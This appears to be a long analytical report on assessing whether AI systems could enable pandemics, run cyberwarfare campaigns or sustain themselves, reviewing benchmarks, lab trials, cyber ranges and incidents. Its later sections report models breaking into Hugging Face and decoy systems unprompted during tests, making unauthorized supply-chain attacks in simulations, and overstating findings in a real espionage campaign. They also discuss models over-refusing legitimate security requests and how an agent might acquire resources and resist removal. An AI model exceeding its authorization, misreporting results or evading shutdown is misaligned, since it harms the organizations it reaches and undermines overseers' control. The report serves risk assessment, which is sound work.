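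Li and colleagues warn that only a low score is informative. A model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that does well may still be unable to combine what it knows in the right order. Yi-34B, a free model from 2023, scored 76% on WMDP's biosecurity questions, where guessing would get 25%. Astra scored 85% in 2026 on a sample of 400 WMDP questions, though perhaps not all of them were about biology. Astra is far more capable than Yi-34B but scored only nine points higher, so an assessor can now learn almost nothing from a high score.

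The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, is harder and closer to laboratory work. In the version OpenAI uses, each of 322 questions describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model has to select every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed once in 16 tries on a question with four statements, and once in 1,024 on a question with ten. Thirty-six expert virologists averaged 22%. Astra scored 56% in OpenAI's test and 58% in SecureBio's, the highest result SecureBio had seen.

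Scores from different versions of a benchmark aren't exactly comparable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another developer's model, uses only the 107 questions that need no image, out of a benchmark of 279. Experts averaged 21% on those 107. The report describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability", and notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

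Astra's large lead over the virologists is credible evidence that a model can diagnose a problem that somebody has already described well. The person who wrote the question did the experiment, noticed which details mattered and put them in technical language. A beginner in a laboratory may not know that anything has gone wrong, and an AI working alone would have to collect those details itself. Making a test more realistic can lower accuracy even when no laboratory is involved. *LABBench2* (2026), a harder version of an earlier biology benchmark, has models write out their answers and find information in papers and files. Their accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model.

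### The trial with 153 novices

Laboratory trials are stronger evidence. The largest public one on beginners is the 153-person trial that CSIS cites, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of experience with the main techniques. From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

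The trial's five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, making a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The main result was the share of participants who succeeded at the middle three, which together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and chose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders, but Hong and colleagues registered the trial in advance and the funders had no authority over its design.

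Four people in the AI group completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, but even at the top of the interval, only about one person in six would have succeeded with AI. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group.

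Results on the separate tasks suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. A later analysis by Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, though this is weaker evidence than it seems because people who get further at one step are bound to be ahead at the next. Overall, the trial fits a modest benefit better than no benefit.

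The results give some support to both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single model, which suggests that watching someone work teaches things that text doesn't. On the other hand, more than half of the novices with neither an AI nor a teacher learned to grow cells, a skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Part of the trouble with assembling DNA also came from work done on a computer. People with AI placed their first orders sooner, but they were no more likely to order the right things because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents.

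This last finding makes the trial less reassuring about newer models. A wrong sequence is a failure of knowledge, and models have improved much faster at knowledge than at hands-on work. Hong and colleagues point to a newer biology-specific model that makes significantly fewer such errors, and they advise against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph. A determined attacker would try harder, although participants who used AI more did no better in the trial.

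The trial tested little of the definition of pandemic AI beyond construction. Participants didn't have to equip a laboratory or buy materials, they did the tasks as separate exercises, and nobody designed anything new. A higher success rate would have been worrying under company thresholds for help to novices, but it would still have left most of the definition untested.

### Trials since then

Trials done entirely on a computer show much larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of biosecurity tasks as those with only the internet. The trial of written virus-recovery protocols also found a large effect. Models help most with the stages that are mental work, which limits the risk only as long as the physical stages remain hard.

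Developers' own trials have mostly tested planning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed only one trial, by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. With groups this small, only a very large difference could be distinguished from chance.

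Anthropic has since tested experts, the group relevant to its higher threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Participants had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, about either rare earths or bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without the model. But no submission for any model has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

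The time saved is an estimate, and the participants' statements are opinions about something they didn't try. People often misjudge how much a tool has helped them. In Hong's trial, participants who had AI came to think it less useful, while those without it came to think it more useful. The feasibility score deserves more weight because it rates the plans themselves. Even the best plans scored poorly, although the estimated time saved almost doubled in the seven weeks between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

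### Making something new

The definition requires *new* pathogens, and the best evidence that AI can create a working virus comes from work on bacteriophages. According to CSIS, scientists in a study published in August 2026 used genomic language models, which learn from DNA sequences much as chatbots learn from text, to write thousands of candidate genomes. They had nearly 300 made and tested them in the laboratory, and sixteen produced viable viruses.

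An AI wrote complete viral genomes and some of them worked. This is a real step, because writing a new viral genome no longer depends on a human designer. But experts tuned the models for the purpose, filtered the candidates, ordered the DNA and did the laboratory work. A success rate of one in 19 is useful only to someone who can make and test hundreds of designs. The viruses infect bacteria, and the result does not show that the method would work for viruses that infect people, or that a model could predict how such a virus would spread.

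General-purpose models are much weaker at biological design than at answering questions about virology. OpenAI now uses four tests of biological design, all based on predicting the results of real experiments, and Astra fell short on each.

| What the model has to predict | Astra's best result | OpenAI's provisional mark |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy virus package their DNA | 0.528 | 0.600 |
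| How single changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which animal receptors let bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus evolves (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

On the first of these, Astra did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529, even though Astra was a large advance in most other fields. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and based three of the four partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so a narrow miss would mean little, but three of the four misses are wide. None of these tasks requires a model to produce a dangerous design, and a model that fails at prediction could still find a working one by trying many, as the bacteriophage researchers did.

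A general model could also make up for its weakness by using specialized tools, which is how a real system would probably work. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested fifteen models on protein-design software. Most could find the right tool, but many failed to run it or plan with it, and some made up its output. The best performers included Claude Sonnet 4, which was well behind the leading models by then. SecureBio's more recent results for Astra are more worrying. The version that doesn't refuse requests rebuilt specialized biology models from published papers and reached 83% of their published performance, up from 69% for Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that produced usable protein designs within the limits on time and computing. By building and using specialized tools, general models are closing the gap with specialized ones faster than OpenAI's prediction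 tests suggest.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have decided

OpenAI has treated models as High in biology since July 2025, beginning with the *ChatGPT agent System Card*. In September 2026 it rated Astra High, not Critical. Astra had exceeded the scores OpenAI set for three of the four written tests of laboratory knowledge, but fell short on all four design tests.

Treating a model as High is a precaution, not a finding that novices can now make weapons. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory trials might change its conclusion. Hong's participants used models from the months when OpenAI first applied the level, including GPT-5 for the last part of the trial, and showed no clear gain in completing the work. The two results are compatible, because the written tests couldn't rule out serious help to novices, and Hong's small, difficult trial neither demonstrated nor excluded such help.

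Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers known weapons, and its higher one, CB-2, covers novel weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic has become less confident in its CB-2 judgments over the year. In June it called its decision on Mythos 5 a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it put Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and in November it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2.

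The reasons have hardly changed since the earlier Mythos Preview. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's findings on that model, lists a habit of overcomplicating plans and an inability to tell workable approaches from unworkable ones. Mythos 5.2 still exaggerated how new its ideas were and cited papers with only superficial relevance. These failures of judgment matter because the higher threshold is about replacing rare experts, whose judgment a team would be short of. A team that already had one good expert could correct many of these mistakes.

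Outsiders have broadly accepted the verdicts but criticized how Anthropic reached them. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2, but says the decision depends heavily on subjective grading by perhaps fewer than ten experts. It also estimates that on one design task, the people Anthropic compared with the model had two to ten times the model's resources. And it criticizes Anthropic for not having a third party check its biology findings, though it did for its autonomy findings. OpenAI let SecureBio test Astra before release, which makes its verdict somewhat easier to trust.

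Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the higher threshold, but doubts that the method would warn of a sudden jump in capability. Each new model does a little better than the last, and Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have changed its decision. Mowshowitz expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

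The doubt is well founded. If poor judgment is all that keeps a model below the threshold, a new training method, better tools or one capable human partner could push it past the threshold without changing its other scores much. Repeating the expert trials on every model before release would probably reveal a jump caused by training, but not one caused by tools built later. A stated pass mark for feasibility would help with jumps from training, since readers could see how far a score of 3 out of 10 is from it.

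### How close any system comes to the definition

As of December 2026, no public evidence shows that any system is a pandemic AI. The evidence is strongest for design and almost absent for production.

| Stage | Strongest public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Genomic models wrote working genomes for new viruses that infect bacteria | Success with viruses that infect people, and without experts to choose among the designs |
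| Acquisition | Models help people write better plans, and one answer on DNA screening earned full marks | A system that gets what it needs from real suppliers by itself |
| Construction | A model's program assembled DNA on a robot | The remaining steps to a live virus, without people at the bench |
| Checking | Astra outscores virologists on written descriptions of failed experiments | A system that takes its own measurements and notices its own failures |
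| Production | Novices made a harmless virus in a trial, with no clear benefit from AI | Any demonstration by an AI working alone |

Different systems also achieved these successes. The genomic models that designed the bacteriophages can't order supplies, and the general models that can plan and use a computer did poorly at predicting which designs would work. An assessor has to consider whether someone could combine the two kinds of model into one system, and the results on rebuilding specialized models suggest that this is getting easier.

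In a more direct test, testers could give a system a budget, a robotic laboratory and access to ordinary suppliers, and ask it to make a new virus that infects only a harmless bacterium and has some property the testers choose. People could load and repair the machines but offer no scientific advice. A system that failed repeatedly, with good tools and plenty of computing time, would very probably not be a pandemic AI. A system that succeeded would have completed all five stages on a small scale. It would still not have met the definition, because making a virus that infects people is a different problem and the test would not cover spread between people, but the case for waiting until someone proves those abilities would be very weak.

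## How to judge whether a system is a cyberwarfare AI

Testers can safely let an AI attack a copy of a network, but as of December 2026 nobody has publicly reported a test in which an AI had to shut down a realistic, defended copy of a power grid or payment system. So assessors have to rely on smaller tests that each cover part of a campaign, and on reports of real attacks.

### What a campaign involves

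To run the kind of campaign the definition describes, an AI must plan the attack, gain access to the target's network, move through it, reach the systems that control a physical process or money, and cause a lasting effect.

Planning includes changing the route when the first one fails. To gain access, an AI might use a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee. The first computer it enters is rarely the one it needs, so it then has to move to others, preferably undetected. When it reaches the control systems, it must understand the process they run, because a random change may do nothing or an operator may reverse it. The definition doesn't require the effect to last, but a two-minute interruption would hardly count as warfare. The wording suggested earlier requires the effect to last 24 hours.

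Most published evidence is about gaining access, partly because a computer can check whether an attack on a program worked. Much less is about control systems, and almost none is about lasting effects.

### How infrastructure differs from an office network

Unlike office networks, industrial networks control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Plants keep this equipment for decades, so much of it is old. Operators also often delay security updates because installing them can mean stopping the plant. An attacker who reaches the equipment may therefore find it poorly protected.

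Other features make the attacker's work harder. Industrial devices often communicate through protocols that office computers don't use, and no two plants have the same layout, so experience from one may not carry over to the next. Many plants also have separate safety systems that halt a process when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Some are purely mechanical, so software can't switch them off. Staff can often run the equipment by hand, too. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but utility workers restored it within hours, largely by operating switches manually.

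An attacker can sometimes disrupt a critical service without reaching the industrial equipment that runs it. In 2021, criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline for about five days as a precaution. An assessor should count such an outcome, because the public loses the service either way.

Banks compare records with each other and can find and reverse false payments. To do lasting damage, an attacker would therefore have to corrupt both the records and their backups, or stop payments for long enough that businesses could not pay each other.

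### How the chances of separate steps combine

If a campaign has six independent steps and an AI has an 80% chance of completing each, it will complete all six only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). At 95% per step, this rises to 74%, so a moderate improvement at each step almost triples the chance of finishing the campaign. Allowing retries, or having steps whose outcomes depend on each other, can change the result just as much.

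| Chance of success at each of six steps | Chance of completing all six |
|---|---|
| 80%, one try | 26% |
| 95%, one try | 74% |
| 80%, with one retry per step | 78% |
| 80%, with unlimited retries, but defenders expel the attacker after half of all failures | 49% |
| 100% in half of all networks and 60% in the rest, one try | 52% |
| 100% in half of all networks and 60% in the rest, with one retry per step | 68% |

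A single retry raises the chance of success at each step from 80% to 96%. If failures had no consequences, an AI with unlimited retries would always finish the attack. But real failures can alert defenders, and if half of them get the attacker thrown out, the chance of finishing is only 49% even with unlimited retries. A test without defenders can therefore make a system look much more dangerous than it is.

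The steps are also rarely independent. An organization that neglects one defense has probably neglected others, so an AI that gets past the first step will tend to get past the rest. In the table's mix of easy and hard networks, the average chance per step is still 80%, but the AI completes the campaign twice as often as it would if the steps were independent. An assessor who multiplies average scores from separate tests can therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two. Retries also help less than they would if each attempt were independent, because a defense that stopped an attack once will probably stop it again.

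### What each kind of test can measure

Isolated challenges give a model one puzzle at a time, such as breaking into a single program to find a hidden piece of text. Testers can run hundreds of them with few resources. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk on tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), criticizes such challenges as too simple and as poor imitations of networks that defenders monitor. Many are also now too easy for the best models. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, leading models have solved all of AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026. On its expert tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

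Exploit-writing benchmarks require a model to turn a software flaw into a working attack. They measure more directly whether the model can gain access to a system, but they don't require it to do anything with that access. If the flaws are already public, the model may have seen the answers in training.

Simulated networks, called cyber ranges, test whether a model can link many steps of an attack. They are expensive to build, so few exist. Success on one network is limited evidence that a model would succeed on others.

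In expert-led assessments, specialists have a model work on real software and check what it finds. These assessments come closest to real targets, but they cover only a few programs and depend on the specialists' judgment.

A system may score low on any of these tests because the testers allowed it too little computing time. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarizes a July AISI briefing, which advised readers to consider how much computing time the testers allowed when interpreting any result. A government or criminal group could pay for far more computing time than a routine test uses.

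### Results on simulated networks

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Its 32 steps would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

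In a later round, described in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. If the steps were independent, raising the chance of success at each step from 96% to 98% would be enough to double the completion rate from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10.

In the same round, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts, which implies a success rate of about 84% per step, compared with 98% on the office network range. This suggests that industrial systems were harder for this model than office networks, although the steps of the two ranges may differ in size.

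AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger defenses than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no planted way in. The models received one objective, to take administrative control of the research part of the network, and no further help.

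Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Attackers could afford to launch repeated attacks at these prices.

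Twelve successes in 12 runs mean that the true success rate on this network is very probably above 78%. The rate on other networks could be much lower. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists many limitations that AISI acknowledged:

- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- It was small and had no real users, cloud services or leftover old equipment.
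- One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onward.
- A mistake in the setup let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

The mistake let the models skip part of the work of gaining access, so the result is weaker evidence that they can do it. The lack of defenders matters more, because an alert security team would have a lot of time to notice an intruder that spends 15 hours on a network. But the network had no old equipment, which probably made it harder to attack than most real ones. AISI also observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. This is good evidence that they can plan and adapt during an attack.

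The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models on real industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios, changed their approach when blocked, and moved physical equipment. In one case, they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. These results suggest that special protocols and unfamiliar layouts are less of an obstacle than Mythos Preview's three successes in ten implied. However, keeping a city without power for a day would be much harder than moving equipment in a laboratory.

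*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a study in which Claude could help hackers develop strategies against controllers that water utilities use. The definition of cyberwarfare AI doesn't count such help to human attackers.

### How OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical

After expert assessments and several days of internal tests, OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the threshold, the first to do so. OpenAI published most of the evidence two days later, when it released Astra.

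Astra's ExploitBench score is the best known, but also the least informative. The benchmark tests whether a model can write working attacks for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra scored 100%, even on the lowest reasoning setting tested. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because Astra had seen some of the flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and broke in using a different one it remembered. That attack isn't evidence that Astra could exploit a flaw it hadn't seen before.

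OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, Astra scored 39.0% on this version and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a set of 869 flaws in a wider range of software. The drop from 100% shows that the original score was misleading, but 39.0% is still high for new flaws in some of the world's most closely examined software. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test without being asked to look for any.

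The tests that OpenAI and Irregular, an outside security company, ran on both models show how far Astra had moved beyond Sol.

| What the model had to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how programs function without their source code (262 compiled versions of 19 programs, four tries each) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Break through components like those in OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
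| Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware (Irregular) | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Complete long attack scenarios (Irregular, average success) | 59% | 27% |
| Avoid detection (Irregular, average success) | 52% | 51% |

Astra improved greatly at everything except avoiding detection, the skill that matters most against human defenders. Its high score on programs without source code matters for infrastructure because makers of industrial equipment rarely publish their source code.

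OpenAI's expert-led assessments are the strongest evidence for the designation. Its specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, along with standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (helper copies of the model). They supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The specialists then found that the test version lacked some of the released version's protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the released version in another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

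These assessments closely match the route to Critical that requires attacks on zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It is debatable whether a browser and an operating system count as "many", although Irregular's tests add zero-days in mobile phones and cloud databases. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it never succeeded against a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The findings may differ because OpenAI and Irregular allowed different amounts of time or mean different things by "hardened".

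The evidence for the other route, which requires novel attack strategies carried out from start to finish, was weaker in September. Irregular's long scenarios came closest to showing this. Zero Energy has since strengthened the evidence, because the models were given only a goal and devised new techniques to reach it. Constantin reports that AISI thinks its results support the Critical rating for both Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's designation looks right, and would have been a sensible precaution even if it were unclear whether the models met the "many" requirement.

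### Whether Astra is a cyberwarfare AI

The Critical designation doesn't settle whether Astra is a cyberwarfare AI, since finding flaws is only part of a campaign. OpenAI considers larger attacks when it plans its safeguards, including disrupting industrial control systems and breaking into international financial systems at a cost of billions of dollars. But the cyber results in Astra's system card don't include a test of either.

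GPT-6.2 Astra can very probably plan an attack, gain access to a network and move through it if nobody is monitoring the network. It is uncertain whether it can do so against human defenders. Other models have operated industrial controls in simulations and laboratories, so it would be surprising if GPT-6.2 Astra could not. No public test has shown any model causing a lasting interruption when safety systems are in place and staff can take manual control.

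An assessor might put GPT-6.2 Astra's chances at 90% for planning, 90% for access, 50% each for moving past defenders and for reaching the controls, and 30% for a lasting effect. Each figure is conditional on success at the earlier stages. Multiplied together, they give the whole campaign a 6% chance of success, below the 25% threshold suggested earlier. A colleague who thought 80%, 80% and 70% more realistic for the last three stages would get 36%, which is above the threshold. The evidence doesn't clearly favor either estimate, so the verdict should be "cannot rule out".

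The case for calling GPT-6.2 Astra a cyberwarfare AI is stronger under a literal reading, because a small water company with one technician also counts as critical infrastructure. Such a company probably has weaker defenses than Zero Energy and nobody on watch at night.

AISI could run a better test using the hardened office network and simulated industrial plant it has already built. It could connect the plant to the network, put human defenders on duty, and ask the model to keep the plant out of service for a day. A model that failed repeatedly with a large budget would probably not be a cyberwarfare AI under the stricter wording.

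### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for others to check its account.

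If that account is accurate, a 2025 model could already carry out most of a real, multi-stage campaign. But people chose the targets and made the main decisions, and the aim was to steal information. Spies want the systems they read to keep running, so their success shows little about whether a model could carry out the last stage of an attack on infrastructure.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while taking the ExploitGym test, though no person had ordered them to. Astra was not involved. OpenAI later ran models in a simulation of the test with decoy systems nearby. With its safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried. This result is reassuring only about this kind of situation. In other simulations, AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust,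 more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The incident was one of several that summer in which models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. This suggests that many real organizations are easier to break into than the hardened targets in tests, so an AI may do damage well before it can handle a network like Zero Energy.

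Criminals have also been using AI agents more often. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) covers a November 24 NCSC report that found a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined cheap open-weight models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software that security professionals use to test their own defenses. One such program was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC stressed that they exploited no new weaknesses.

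Three weeks earlier, British officials had seen no rise in attacks to match the number of flaws that AI was uncovering, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The two statements are compatible because attackers were using AI more often, but mostly against old weaknesses, while the newly discovered flaws went largely unexploited.

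On December 5, according to Newsweek, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Of these reports, this one comes closest to the definition because it concerns critical infrastructure. But "AI-enabled" can describe a campaign that people run with some help from a model, and attackers can target a power company without interrupting the power. In its November announcement, *Cyber chief*, the NCSC said it expected AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. The FBI's warning suggests that this estimate may have been too slow, at least for attempted attacks.

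### Whether defenders gain as much

Some people think models like Astra will make computers safer on balance, because defenders have full access to their own source code and can find and repair flaws before attackers find them. There are signs of this already. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, pointed out in November that the Linux operating system project had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. During a two-week exercise, AISI used leading models to find and fix several real faults in a staging copy of its own research platform. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* describes a pilot in which British government teams used AI to find weaknesses in public government code. After the expert-led assessments, Astra wrote patches for the flaws it had found.

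Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, disagrees. According to Martin, Chismon argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are largely organizational. An attacker can let an AI agent try things and lose nothing if it breaks a machine, but a hospital or power company that let an agent change its systems without supervision could cause the outage it wanted to prevent.

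Developers' safeguards can also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that models have been refusing many legitimate requests from security teams. OpenAI responded in August by giving vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer requests. That should help large security teams, but a small utility may have no one who could use it.

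ExploitBench gives a model a description of a flaw and the patch that fixes it, which is roughly what an attacker has once the patch is public. If a model can turn these into a working attack within hours, releasing a patch puts everyone who hasn't installed it in more danger. Browsers update themselves within days, so their users will probably be safer overall. Industrial plants may wait months for a chance to stop their equipment and install a patch, and some of their devices are too old to get patches.

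AI therefore probably helps defenders more than attackers in well-maintained software, but probably helps attackers more in infrastructure, at least for some years. Keeping the strongest models away from attackers gives infrastructure operators more time, but perhaps not much. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open-weight model as capable as Astra will appear between January and April 2027, and few power companies can replace their old controllers by then.

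## How to judge whether a system is a self-sustaining AI

The definition of self-sustaining AI doesn't require harm, so an assessor checks whether a system keeps running, gets what it needs and is hard to remove, rather than looking for an outbreak or blackout. A system can meet some of these criteria and fail others. For example, an agent that has run an online shop for a year has kept running and earned money, but its owner can shut it down by closing an account.

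### Operating indefinitely

To keep running, a system needs a copy of its model on a working computer, a record of what it was doing, and access to its money and accounts. Any of these can fail when a disk breaks, a software update disables other software, a supplier changes its terms or a password expires. The system has to notice and repair these faults with no engineer on call. If it keeps its memory in files, it also has to keep those files accurate for months.

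It makes more sense for an assessor to ask whether an agent survives than whether its weights do. The agent is the running model together with its goals, records, money and accounts. The weights of a popular open-weight model will exist for as long as anyone keeps a copy, even if nobody is running them. If all the agent's machines go down and a backup elsewhere starts up with the same records and enough money to continue, the agent has survived.

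Since no test can run forever, testers have to estimate how often the system fails. Suppose they run it 20 times for a month each and it never fails. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with a 14% chance of failure each month, which would give the system only about a one in six chance of lasting a year. Testers could learn more in the same time by breaking things on purpose, such as by deleting a file the system relies on and seeing whether it recovers.

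Rare collapses matter more than average performance in judging whether a system can sustain itself. In 2025 the testing company Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending-machine business. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it lost track of orders or got stuck on something irrelevant, and it seldom recovered. Those models are long out of date, but an agent that does well in nine months out of ten and ruins itself in the tenth will not operate indefinitely, whatever its average profit.

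### Acquiring resources

An agent acquires resources if it can find income, receive and hold the money, rent a computer with it, and get a copy of itself running there. The middle two steps are partly a legal problem. Banks and cloud companies generally want to know who their customer is, and an AI isn't a legal person, so it needs a person or company to hold its accounts unless it deceives them.

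It is debatable whether the work of hired technicians counts as a pandemic AI's own, but hired help should count for a self-sustaining AI, because hiring people is one way of acquiring resources. However, a helper who holds the agent's accounts in their own name could take its money or shut it down. An assessor should therefore allow human helpers but check what happens when one of them quits.

An agent built on a closed model can pay for access, but the developer can cut it off because the weights are on machines that the developer or its partners control. To run independently, the agent would first have to obtain the weights. Agents built on open-weight models avoid this step, so these models are the most likely basis for a self-sustaining AI even though they are less capable.

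A system's ability to sustain itself also depends partly on its surroundings, such as the tools it can use. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, instead of only reading data. As such tools spread, a system could cross the threshold without any change to its model.

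### Who is trying to stop it

In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Even a profit would not have shown that Claude could defend its existence, because Anthropic could have closed the shop at any moment and Claude had nothing to defend against. An AI that runs a business with its owner's consent can meet most of the definition of a self-sustaining AI while still depending on that consent.

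*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) rates twelve published scenarios of lost control over AI by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The shop agent is at the bottom of both scales. A fraud agent that several police forces have failed to remove would be high on persistence but perhaps only moderate on severity. The definition of self-sustaining AI is almost entirely about persistence, so showing that a system meets it does not establish how severe the harm is.

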